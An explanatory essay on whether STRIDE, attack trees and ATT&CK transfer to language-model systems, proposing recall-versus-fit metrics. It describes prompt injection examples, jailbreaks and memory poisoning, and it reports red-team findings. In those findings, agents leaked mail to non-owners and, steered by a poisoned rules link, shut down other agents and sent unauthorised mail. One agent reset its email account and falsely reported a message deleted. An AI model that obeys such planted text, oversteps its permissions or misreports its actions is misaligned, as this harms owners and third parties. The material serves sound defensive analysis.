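# Threat modelling taxonomies and language model safety: do STRIDE, attack trees and MITRE ATT&amp;CK transfer?

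## What is threat modelling, and how can its lists be tested?

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how a system could fail or come under attack, and what to do about it, preferably before it is built. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, describes it as analysing "representations of a system" for security and privacy concerns. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong with it, and what its owners will do. Engineers have several ways to work out what can go wrong. STRIDE supplies six prompts for finding threats, attack trees break an attacker's goal into steps, and MITRE ATT&CK is a matrix of techniques that defenders have observed in real intrusions. All three come from conventional software and networks, but people now apply them to language models too. The value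 of doing so depends largely on whether the resulting lists help people identify kinds of failure before they happen or only classify them afterwards.

### Four questions and a diagram

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. The first is "What are we working on?" The team answers it by drawing a picture of the system, for which it identifies the users, active components, data and trust boundaries, according to a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The second is "What can go wrong?" Here the team lists threats, and STRIDE, attack trees and ATT&CK are all used for this step. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" The team decides how to handle each threat, and *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives the options as mitigating,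 eliminating, accepting or transferring the risk. The fourth is "Did we do a good job?"

Threat modelling takes days of work. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, looked at 20 projects by Toreon, a Belgian security firm. The projects typically involved around ten people, from business owners to developers, and took the firm's experts about 69 hours on average.

The picture is usually a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. Engineers add trust boundaries, which are lines that mark where data or control passes between parts they trust to different degrees. Here is a diagram for an imaginary tool that helps a firm sort job applications.

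```
  OUTSIDE              |   INSIDE THE FIRM
                       |
                       |    recruiter
                       |        |
                       |        | criteria
                       |        v
  applicant --- CV ----|--> web application <------> CV store
            <-- mail --|---     |      ^
                       |        |      |
                       | prompt |      | score, or request to send mail
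                       |        v      |
                       |    language model
```

The vertical line is a trust boundary. Anyone can send a CV across it, so a careful engineer checks each CV for size, format and viruses. The CV then goes into the store. Later, the application combines it with the recruiter's criteria and passes both to the language model as a single prompt.

### What is different about a language model

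A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, appends it and repeats. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the model is given to read all go into that one sequence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that these sources deserve different levels of trust, yet the same layers of the network process all of them with no hard barrier between them. Nothing inside the box marked "language model" corresponds to the line on the diagram. If the applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model may treat it as an order from the recruiter.

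Telephone exchanges once had a similar problem. They took commands over the same channel as voices, so callers could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases got a comparable fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will get one, because they don't inherently distinguish data from instructions.

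Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, express this difficulty mathematically. Suppose someone inspects one of the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it turns tokens into) and has to guess whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At TV = 0.98, even the best possible guesser is wrong once in a hundred times. Some overlap is certain for raw tokens, since words such as "the" and "you" occur in both instructions and data. For deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without deriving it,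 so the result is weaker than it first looks. The result also doesn't cover designs in which a separate program decides which actions to allow. Partial defences have improved in any case, as the International AI Safety Report (2025) noted declining success rates for prompt injection.

Refusal also differs from a permission check. In ordinary software, code checks the user's account against a list and blocks requests the account isn't allowed to make. Developers get a model to refuse by training it further on sample answers and human preferences, which makes refusal likely but not guaranteed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes requests that are within a model's capabilities but outside its safety training, so it answers when it should refuse. An attacker who can alter the model's parameters can remove the refusals entirely. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways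 to fool AI* reports that developers also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but NIST warns that these filters may fail in the same cases as the model.

An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts over several steps. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out the tool calls in it, such as running a search or sending mail, and feeds the results back in as new input. Each round can bring in more text from strangers, and the possible harm grows as the model gets more tools. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In the recruiting tool, a model that only scores CVs can give a bad candidate a good score, while one that can also send mail might send out other applicants' details. Separating instructions from data would not remove every danger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out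 that hostile data can do damage as the argument of a tool call, such as a wrong address, even when the model obeys no outside instruction.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and misuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, asking a children's chatbot to play a pirate is a jailbreak if it gets the chatbot to use a mild swear word.

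Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in a model's input. In direct prompt injection, the user types them, as when a visitor to a bank's help page tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and write limericks. In indirect prompt injection, they are hidden in content that the model reads. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) gives the example of his own website, which includes a comment with the instruction that any language model summarising the page should praise his training courses. The comment counts as an incident only when a model obeys it.

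A person misuses a model when they use it to cause harm, with or without a jailbreak. Someone who asks a model for fifty glowing reviews of a café that nobody has visited is misusing it, even if the model had no rule against writing them. NIST's category of "misuse enablement" is narrower and covers only attempts to get round a restriction, so it would exclude the café reviews.

### Procedures and catalogues

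STRIDE and attack trees are procedures that an engineer applies to a particular system to find threats to it, possibly including attacks that nobody has tried yet. ATT&CK is a catalogue of what people have already seen or described, as is the list of ten leading risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Yskout and colleagues found that experienced threat modellers seldom consult catalogues systematically and rely on their own expertise, while some businesses believe that dealing with a "top 10" can replace threat analysis.

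The two can also work together. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a method that starts from a data flow diagram and then draws threats from catalogues. A list's appearance doesn't show which of the two it is. PHANTOM-B looks like a filing system, with eight headings for language model threats, but Shostack intends the headings as prompts that lead from a general threat to specific ones, and concedes that a specific threat may be hard to put back under a heading.

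A catalogue is easier to test than a procedure because it has dated versions that anyone can look up. A procedure produces a list only when somebody runs it, and two teams may produce different lists. A fair test of a procedure such as STRIDE therefore needs a list that a team wrote down at a known date. Running STRIDE today on a system from 2022 proves little, because the analyst already knows what happened to such systems.

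### Recall in advance and fit afterwards

Threat modelling has no standard measure for answering the question "Did we do a good job?" Yskout and colleagues called for validated metrics in 2020, and five years later Jedrzejewski and colleagues still found no agreed benchmark. Shostack suggests tracking whether incident reports become fewer or less severe over the long run. That is sensible for a company, but the result depends on the quality of the repairs as well as the quality of the list, so a narrower test assesses only the list.

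Freeze a list L at a date t, collect the incidents that happen after t, and assign each to a class. Then:

- Recall in advance = incidents after t whose class was in L ÷ all incidents after t
- Fit afterwards = incidents after t that today's list has a place for ÷ all incidents after t

Suppose the owners of the recruiting tool list five threats in January. Ten incidents follow, and the owners revise the list in December.

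| Class | Incidents | On January list | On December list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a stolen password | 2 | yes | yes |
| Leak of stored CVs | 1 | yes | yes |
| Overloaded website | 1 | yes | yes |
| Alteration of a stored CV | 0 | yes | yes |
| Applicant under a false name | 0 | yes | yes |
| Instructions hidden in a CV | 2 | no | yes |
| Model invents a qualification | 2 | no | yes |
| Jailbreak by a recruiter | 1 | no | yes |
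| Misuse: false reasons for rejection, written to order | 1 | no | yes |

Fit afterwards is 10/10, but recall in advance is only 4/10. Someone who saw only the December list couldn't tell that it had missed six of the ten incidents when it might have helped.

Published validations tend to report fit, meaning how well a taxonomy covers the incidents it is tested on. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, placed all 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 into nine domains. But the taxonomy dates from that November, and the literature search behind it ran to the same month. No incident in the sample came after the list, so the perfect score does not measure recall. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) matched 8,356 generated risk scenarios, 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures of AI agents against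 an older taxonomy, then used recurring themes among the unmatched ones to extend it. This is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, but it raises fit by construction. A better measure of foresight would be the share left unmatched in the first pass, counting only incidents later than the older taxonomy.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closer to testing foresight. It compares the risks that developers and researchers envisioned with the harms in incident reports, using the same categories for both. But it compares how common each category is in each source, and those frequencies can match even if the warnings came after the incidents.

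Recall is worth calculating by class as well as by incident, because repeated attacks can distort the incident count. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, cautions that a large number of findings from a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) may be one attack repeated. If the table had contained two thousand doctored CVs using the same trick, instead of two, recall by incident would have dropped from 40% to 0.2%. Recall by class would have stayed the same, since January's list included three of the seven classes that occurred.

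### Precision, and how wide a class should be

A list can achieve high recall by naming every conceivable threat, but this lowers its precision, the share of listed threats that are correct. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured both for STRIDE with final-year master's students, who analysed an online newspaper system. The ten teams from the study's first two years averaged about 21 correct threats, 5 incorrect ones and 39 overlooked, with a mean precision of 0.81 and a mean recall of 0.36.

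The recall of 0.36 measures how many of the threats already in STRIDE's reference trees the students found, not how well they could foresee unlisted ones. Two experts judged the teams' work and counted a threat as correct only if it matched a branch of those trees. A team that noticed a real threat missing from the trees would therefore have lost precision. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), which compared two ways of applying the method, did not count missed threats and so reported no recall.

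When L is tested against later incidents, precision is the share of its entries that match at least one incident. January's list has a precision of 3/5. This may understate the list's quality, because an entry without a matching incident may be a threat that the owners fixed in time or one whose victims didn't report it.

These numbers can't be interpreted until someone decides how broad each class is. Aalto University's *Threats and Risks*, a course page, defines tampering, one of the six STRIDE prompts, as an attacker modifying something. If that one word replaced the January list, the two intruders with stolen passwords, the two doctored CVs, the jailbreak and the false rejection letters could all count as tampering. Recall would rise to 6/10 and precision to 1/1, but the owners would not learn where trouble will enter or what to change. Huwyler's Misuse domain has a similar problem, because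 it covers 61% of the incidents and groups prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation together.

Classes can also be too narrow. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) had a model label mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports. A fixed scheme of ten categories seemed to miss nothing. When the model could invent its own labels, it produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates, for 96 mentions. With labels that narrow, almost any new mention would count as unforeseen.

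A class of threat has a workable width if an engineer can tell from it what to change. "Instructions hidden in documents that the model reads" qualifies because it identifies a flow on the diagram. "White text in a PDF" is too narrow, because the same defence should also deal with tiny text. Whoever sets the width has to do so before looking at the incidents, because afterwards it is too easy to stretch January's "alteration of a stored CV" to cover a CV that the applicant doctored before sending it.

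## How do STRIDE, attack trees and ATT&CK arrive at their lists?

A small web shop can illustrate all three methods. Customers place orders through a web application, which looks up accounts, products and past orders in a database and sends payment requests to a card company.

```
   OUTSIDE                  |   THE SHOP
                            |
   customer ---- order -----|---> web           ---- query --->  database
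            <--- page ------|---- application   <-- records ---
                            |       |    ^
                            |       |    |
   card     <--- charge ----|-------+    |
   company  ---- result ----|------------+
```

One common attack on such shops is SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a search box and the database runs them. An engineer can find this attack with any of the three methods, but in a different way with each.

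### STRIDE

STRIDE began as a Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which recommended that every product team look for six kinds of threat while designing its software. The memo appeared in an internal journal, and Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the public couldn't read it for more than a decade. Around the same time, Shostack and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote a paper on smart cards that presented the threats they had thought of as experts, whereas Kohnfelder and Garg gave developers a way to look for threats to their own products.

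Each letter stands for the loss of a property that the system ought to have.

| Prompt | Property at risk | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in as a customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | A customer changes the price in an order |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record to prove it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger reads customers' addresses |
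| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the shop offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer gains an administrator's powers |

The memo contained headings and examples, but no step-by-step procedure. Microsoft later added one called STRIDE per element, which *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes as usable by non-experts. An engineer goes through the data flow diagram one element at a time and considers only the STRIDE categories that apply to that type of element.

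| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Spoofing and repudiation apply only to outside parties and processes, since only these have an identity to steal or an action to deny. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007) is a teaching aid for developers, testers and managers, many of whom were new to the security terms.

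The web shop has two outside parties, one process, one data store and six flows. That makes 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 6 × 3 = 31 combinations. For one of them, information disclosure at the database, an engineer asks how someone could read records they shouldn't see. The engineer might answer that a thief could steal a backup, or that a stranger could use SQL injection.

The engineer still has to come up with answers to the question the table raises. Microsoft's reference book on STRIDE helps by providing twelve trees of typical threats. Scandariato and colleagues explain that the analyst goes through the relevant tree and discards any threat ruled out by the assumptions about the system. STRIDE is therefore a procedure that includes a catalogue of threats.

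A threat's letter suggests a type of defence. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), for example, pairs information disclosure with access control and encryption. The letters overlap, however. SQL injection is also tampering if the commands change a price, and elevation of privilege if they create a new administrator. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the six categories are not a rigorous classification. The overlap does little harm when the aim is to find threats, because the engineer gets several chances to notice the same one. It matters more in a test of foresight, where two people might assign the same incident to different classes.

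Kohnfelder and Garg didn't consider STRIDE's six categories complete, and they added a list of threats that software alone can't fully deal with. These include administrators who turn against their employer, thieves with physical access to a machine, and trusted suppliers whose products send users' data home without permission. For example, the web shop's administrator could sell the customer list without breaking into anything.

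In a variant called STRIDE per interaction, the engineer goes through exchanges such as "customer sends order to web application" instead of single elements, and looks up each type of exchange in a longer table. Shostack considered this variant too complex to use without the table at hand.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) has the engineer start with the attacker's goal at the top of a tree, then write the ways of reaching it, then the ways of achieving each of those, and so on. Most branches are alternatives, which Schneier calls OR nodes. At an AND node, the attacker has to complete every step below it. In his example of a safe, a thief who wants to overhear the combination must both eavesdrop on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

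Here is a small tree for the web shop, in which every branching point is an OR unless marked otherwise.

```
Get the customers' addresses
|
+-- Send database commands through the search box
|
+-- Log in as the shop's administrator  (AND)
|     |
|     +-- Get the password
|     |     +-- Guess it
|     |     +-- Trick the administrator into revealing it
|     |
|     +-- Get the code that the shop sends to the administrator's phone
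|
+-- Bribe an employee
```

SQL injection is the first branch. To protect the addresses, the shop has to block all three main branches, because the attacker needs only one of them. Within the second branch, however, protecting either the password or the phone code is enough. An engineer can add costs or likelihoods to the steps and calculate which attack is cheapest or most likely to succeed.

In Schneier's method, the engineer lists the possible goals, tries to think of all the attacks against each, and works down the tree. Someone else then adds whatever the engineer missed, and the two may repeat this over several months. The method has no equivalent of STRIDE's table of prompts and elements, so nothing in the tree shows where an attack is missing. Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

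The choice of goals matters just as much. More work on the tree above won't turn up a flood of requests that takes the shop offline, because that attack doesn't reveal any addresses. It belongs in a separate tree with a different goal. With STRIDE, the engineer would have found it under denial of service. But the bribed employee isn't on the shop's data flow diagram, so an engineer who went through the diagram element by element could easily miss him.

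Schneier's larger example is a tree of ways to read a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but the tree contained many easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types or modifying the program on the victim's computer. The tree put these known attacks next to each other, so people could see that they were worrying about the wrong one.

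Engineers can reuse a finished attack tree. A company that encrypts its email with PGP could attach Schneier's PGP attack tree to its own tree without knowing much about encryption. This saves work, but it also carries over any gaps in the original.

### ATT&CK

An engineer using ATT&CK starts from intrusions into other people's systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, developed it for exercises on its own network. One team imitated known attackers while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common list of what attackers do. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013. That version dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE released ATT&CK to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

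The matrix has grown considerably since then. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks as of October 2026. The number of techniques understates the growth, because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly to reduce it.

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an intruder's immediate aim, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a procedure is how a known intruder did it. Suppose a criminal group breaks into a bookseller's network through SQL injection on its website. The tactic is initial access, the technique is "Exploit Public-Facing Application", and the procedure is the specific SQL injection this group used. If the group then gathers customer records and copies them out of the network, those steps belong to the tactics of collection and exfiltration.

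To apply this to the web shop, an engineer selects the techniques relevant to its systems and checks whether the shop could prevent or at least notice each one. Some techniques look like ordinary work. An intruder with a stolen password logs in just as an employee would, so an alarm at every login would be useless. The shop might instead watch for logins at unusual hours or from unfamiliar places. Strom and colleagues advise against treating the matrix as a checklist and consider covering every technique unrealistic.

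They also point out that ATT&CK doesn't list every way to attack a piece of software, and refer readers to other MITRE catalogues for that. If a programming mistake lets customers of this shop use a discount code twice, the engineer won't find it in the matrix. STRIDE might lead the engineer to it, since tampering applies to the order the customer sends.

### How a technique gets into ATT&CK

The editors at MITRE look for evidence that attackers use a technique. Strom and colleagues divide this evidence into four categories.

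| Category | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe its use in real attacks |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists |
| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to publish |
| Unreported | No source describes its use by attackers, though security researchers may have published it |

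The editors judge underreported techniques by the source's credibility, and unreported ones by how useful they would be and how likely attackers are to adopt them. A technique can therefore enter ATT&CK before anyone has seen an intruder use it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists public reports of threats and incidents as the main source, but also includes research close to what attackers commonly do, because attackers often adopt new techniques quickly.

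The editors then decide whether the behaviour needs its own entry by comparing it with existing techniques. They consider what it achieves, how it works, what it requires, and how defenders could detect or prevent it. Strom and colleagues give process injection and SQL injection as examples. Process injection, in which an intruder runs malicious code inside a legitimate program, received its own entry because many groups use it and it differs enough from related techniques. SQL injection has many variations that call for much the same defences, so the authors recommend describing it under "Exploit Public-Facing Application". Its absence from the list of technique names therefore does not mean that MITRE overlooked it.

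MITRE deliberately ties the matrix to incidents. Strom and colleagues want it to contain threats that defenders are likely to meet, and to leave out theoretical ones that are too difficult or unrewarding for attackers to bother with. Defenders can't prepare for every imaginable attack, so a record of what attackers actually do helps them decide where to spend their time. The matrix therefore lags behind new attacks by design. In fields with few recorded attacks, such as building automation, Strom and colleagues accept that a similar catalogue may need many theoretical entries, but they wouldn't call it ATT&CK. MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

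The choice left ATT&CK without a tactic for damaging or disrupting a system until 2019, because MITRE had concentrated on intruders who steal information. MITRE then added one, called Impact, in response to ransomware, disk wiping, the manipulation of financial transactions and large denial-of-service attacks. Engineers using STRIDE had been able to consider damage and disruption since 1999, under tampering and denial of service, and Kohnfelder and Garg gave formatting a hard disk as an example of tampering. But these categories are much broader than an ATT&CK technique, so an engineer would still have had to work out that criminals might encrypt the shop's orders and demand money for the key.

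An ATT&CK entry added after a technique's first use can still help later targets. If intruders use a new technique against a bookseller in March and MITRE includes it in its October release, the web shop can prepare for it before Christmas. Strom and colleagues describe this as moving from asking what did happen to asking what could happen. A frozen copy of ATT&CK could therefore have high recall on future attacks, as long as attackers mostly repeat themselves. It will miss the first use of a new technique unless MITRE had already added that technique based on research.

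### How many known threats do analysts find?

Experiments on conventional software provide a baseline for how well people use these methods.

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE per element over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed the online newspaper system, assuming it had no logins, access controls, logging or encryption. They attended lectures on the method, used the twelve threat trees, and spent an average of 25 hours per team, about half of it writing up the threats. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with logins and access controls.

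Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, compared the two variants of STRIDE. They randomly assigned 110 master's students to 27 teams, which spent up to four hours analysing a remote home-monitoring system. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element and thirteen used STRIDE per interaction. Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, and gave them about two hours.

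| Study | Method | Teams | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | STRIDE per element | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | STRIDE per element | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | STRIDE per element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | STRIDE per interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* | STRIDE per element | 12 | 0.40 | not measured |
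| *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* | STRIDE per interaction | 10 | 0.43 | not measured |

On average, then, teams overlooked between roughly 40% and 70% of the threats on the experimenters' lists. Recall was higher in 2018, but Tuma and Scandariato used a newer version of STRIDE per element, a different system and a different way of counting missed threats, so the increase doesn't show that the students were better or that the method had improved. The comparison between the two variants within their experiment is more reliable. The difference in recall was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the teams that used STRIDE per interaction also drew somewhat larger diagrams and had more complicated instructions, either of which might explain it.

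Results differed widely between teams. In the first two years of the newspaper study, the best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that students kept forgetting, but found none. They suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students, since the trees for denial of service alone led to 20. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how many threats they had missed.

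Precision depends heavily on how the experimenters mark the answers. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or the assumptions behind it. One team submitted 7 correct threats and 63 incorrect ones, which helped lower the average. The low scores may therefore reflect incomplete forms as much as problems with STRIDE.

None of these experiments included a group that worked without STRIDE, so they can't show how many threats the students would have found anyway. In the third year of the newspaper study, the four teams assumed that some kind of login existed before they used STRIDE. Afterwards they wrote requirements for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and checks for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how customers could tell the real newspaper from a fake one. The prompts may have led them to these ideas, but so may the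 extra time they spent on the system.

### Attack trees and professional analysts

The evidence on attack trees is thinner. In 2009, Opdahl and Sindre compared them with misuse cases, in which analysts take each function of a system and describe how someone could abuse it. Scandariato and colleagues report that the 63 students in that experiment tended to find more threats with attack trees, but that Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. Precision and recall therefore can't be calculated, and some of the extra threats may have been mistakes.

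A later experiment, *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, produced the same pattern with professionals at their workplaces. Misuse cases tended to be better at drawing attention to threats from earlier stages of development. Such comparisons remain rare, and *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) mentions only a few between attack trees and other kinds of threat model.

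Counting threats also gives trivial and disastrous ones equal weight. For the web shop, one way to steal the whole customer database matters more than several ways to make a page load slowly. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk from the start, in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats with both methods in a given time, but twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. Recall based on a simple count would not have shown this difference.

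### Lists written by experts

The answer key for the newspaper system came from STRIDE's own trees. For the home monitoring system, one researcher wrote a separate list to fit each team's diagram. Neither system's answer key came from incidents that happened after the students finished. Such incidents could hardly have existed for the newspaper system, because no publisher is likely to run a website without logins, access controls or encryption.

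Experts can overlook threats too. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, security experts and graduate students analysed the same case using bow-tie diagrams, which place an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The students found most of the experts' threats and some that the experts had not listed.

Recall against later incidents could be higher than in these experiments, because real attackers often use familiar methods, and students in the 2018 experiment found familiar threats such as phishing, stolen passwords and SQL injection most easily. It could also be lower, because future incidents may include kinds of attack that were also missing from the experts' lists.

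The studies show that users can miss a threat even when their method includes it. Every threat the newspaper teams overlooked was in the trees they had been told to use. When a team fails to predict an incident, it is therefore worth checking whether STRIDE lacked a prompt for it or the team didn't follow the right prompt far enough. A new prompt would help in the first case, but in the second it would just lengthen a list that people already struggle to finish.

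## What does STRIDE find in a language model application?

An email assistant is a good test of STRIDE because most of it is ordinary software built around a language model. The assistant in this example has a single owner, who asks it to find old messages, summarise them and send replies. A program searches the mailbox for relevant messages (retrieval), adds notes from earlier conversations (memory) and passes all of this to the model as one prompt. When the model's output contains a call to the send-mail tool, the program carries it out.

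```
  OUTSIDE               |   THE ASSISTANT
                        |
                        |   +---------+ --- prompt ----------> language
  owner --- request ----|-->|         | <-- text, tool call -- model
        <-- answer -----|---|         |
                        |   | program | --- notes -----------> memory
                        |   |         | <-- notes ------------
                        |   |         |
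                        |   |         | <-- old messages ----- mailbox
                        |   +---------+                           ^
                        |        |                                |
                        |        | order to send                  |
                        |        v                                |
  other <-- mail -------|--- send-mail tool                       |
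  people -- mail -------|-----------------------------------------+
```

The diagram has two outside parties, three processes, two data stores and ten flows. The chart used for the web shop gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 10 × 3 = 58 combinations of an element and a letter. The table gives typical answers, with the ten flows in one row.

| Element | Ordinary software threats | Threats that depend on the model |
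|---|---|---|
| Owner | S: a thief logs in with the owner's password. R: the owner denies having ordered a message, and no record exists | R: the owner blames the model for a message that the owner did order |
| Other people | S: a sender forges a colleague's address. R: a sender denies having written | S: a stranger claims to be the owner, and the model goes along with it |
| Program | S: a fake login page imitates it. T: a malicious update changes its code. R: it keeps no log. I: an error page reveals its mail password. D: a malformed attachment crashes it. E: a bug lets an attacker run commands | E: it carries out any tool call in the model's output, whoever's text led to the call |
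| Language model | S: a fake server answers in its place. T: an intruder swaps the model file. D: a flood of requests overloads it | T: someone plants text in the training data. R: nobody can tell which text led to a tool call. I: it repeats private training data. D: a message sets off an extremely long answer. T or E: a user jailbreaks it |
| Send-mail tool | S: another program poses as the assistant. T: an intruder changes the recipient. R: it doesn't record who ordered a message. D: mass mailing gets the account blocked. E: it can send from every account in the firm | I: the model fills in a stranger's address and attaches private mail |
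| Mailbox | T: an intruder edits messages. I: an intruder reads them. D: junk fills it up | I: the model quotes a message to someone who shouldn't see it |
| Memory | T: an intruder edits the notes. I: an intruder reads them. D: an intruder deletes them | T: a stranger's message gets the model to save a false note, which affects later answers |
| Flows | T: someone alters mail on its way. I: someone reads it. D: someone cuts the connection | T: an old message brings a stranger's instructions into the prompt |

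Anyone who has run a mail server would recognise the threats in the middle column. Those in the right column also fit STRIDE's categories, but an engineer would find them only by knowing that text can steer a model. For example, one threat is tampering with the flow of old messages into the program. An engineer who had never heard of prompt injection would probably think of someone altering a message in transit, and add encryption. Encryption doesn't help, because the hostile message arrives exactly as its author wrote it. STRIDE directs the engineer to the right data flow but not to the attack, so the table shows only that these threats fit the categories once they are known.

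Similar agents have failed in several of these ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, memory files, a chat server and control of a computer, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. They wanted to show which failures were possible, and didn't measure how often each occurs. One researcher, who didn't own the agent, cited a deadline and asked for a list of recent mail. The agent supplied 124 records and then the text of nine messages unrelated to the researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. Both cases are information disclosure at the mailbox, and an ordinary access check on the person asking would have prevented both.

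An attack on an agent's memory was harder to spot on a diagram. A researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a set of rules and keep a link to them in its memory. The rules were in an online document that the researcher could still edit, and the researcher later added "holidays" on which the agent should behave in certain ways. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the chat server and sent unauthorised mail. This is tampering, but the engineer of the email assistant would miss it by treating memory as a store inside the trust boundary. The diagram needs another arrow wherever a note in memory can link to something outside that boundary.

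### Failures without a letter

In another of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent to keep a made-up password secret from the agent's owner, and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting mail. It proposed resetting its whole email account instead, and did so after the researcher approved twice. This cut the agent off from its mail, and the owner had to set up its email again. The secret email was still on the provider's website, although the agent had reported it deleted.

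An engineer could file the lost access under denial of service, but that category prompts questions about floods of requests and crashes. None of the six categories prompts an engineer to ask whether the assistant might choose a wildly disproportionate way to do a small job or invent a meeting in a summary, or whether the owner might approve replies without reading them. STRIDE also doesn't cover misuse by the owner. If the owner has the assistant write a hundred abusive messages to a neighbour, nobody has stolen an identity, altered data or exceeded their rights, and the system is working as designed.

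### What changes the results

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, then applied STRIDE to four systems. They adapted the STRIDE categories so that tampering, for example, covers changes to training data, retrieved documents, the model's inputs and outputs, and the settings of the computer it runs on. They then scored each risk with CVSS, a standard scale on which 10 is the most severe. One system is an agent that assists a user, much like the email assistant. These are some of its eleven risks, with two scores where they considered two routes of attack.

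| Risk | Letters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of sensitive data | I | 6.3 or 7.5 |
| Sounds that the speech recogniser mistakes for commands | S, T, I, D | 7.4 |
| Hidden instruction in an email, which the agent carries out | T, I, D, E | 7.1 |
| Insider changes or reads data | T, I, D | 6.3 |
| Fake server | S, T, I, D | 5.1 |
| Missing logs | T, R | 5.0 or 5.5 |

Eight of the eleven risks have more than one STRIDE letter. That makes sense for the malicious email, since the hidden instruction might change files, leak them, delete them or take over the machine. But it also means the letters do little to distinguish the risks, and a single score doesn't show which of the email's four outcomes is worst. Most of the eleven risks would apply to any online service.

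The CVSS scores depend on where the model runs. An attacker who poses as the user rates 6.4 when the model runs in the cloud and 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs the device or malicious software on it. Moia and colleagues also consider dishonest insiders a greater danger when another company runs the servers, but CVSS has no way to reflect this.

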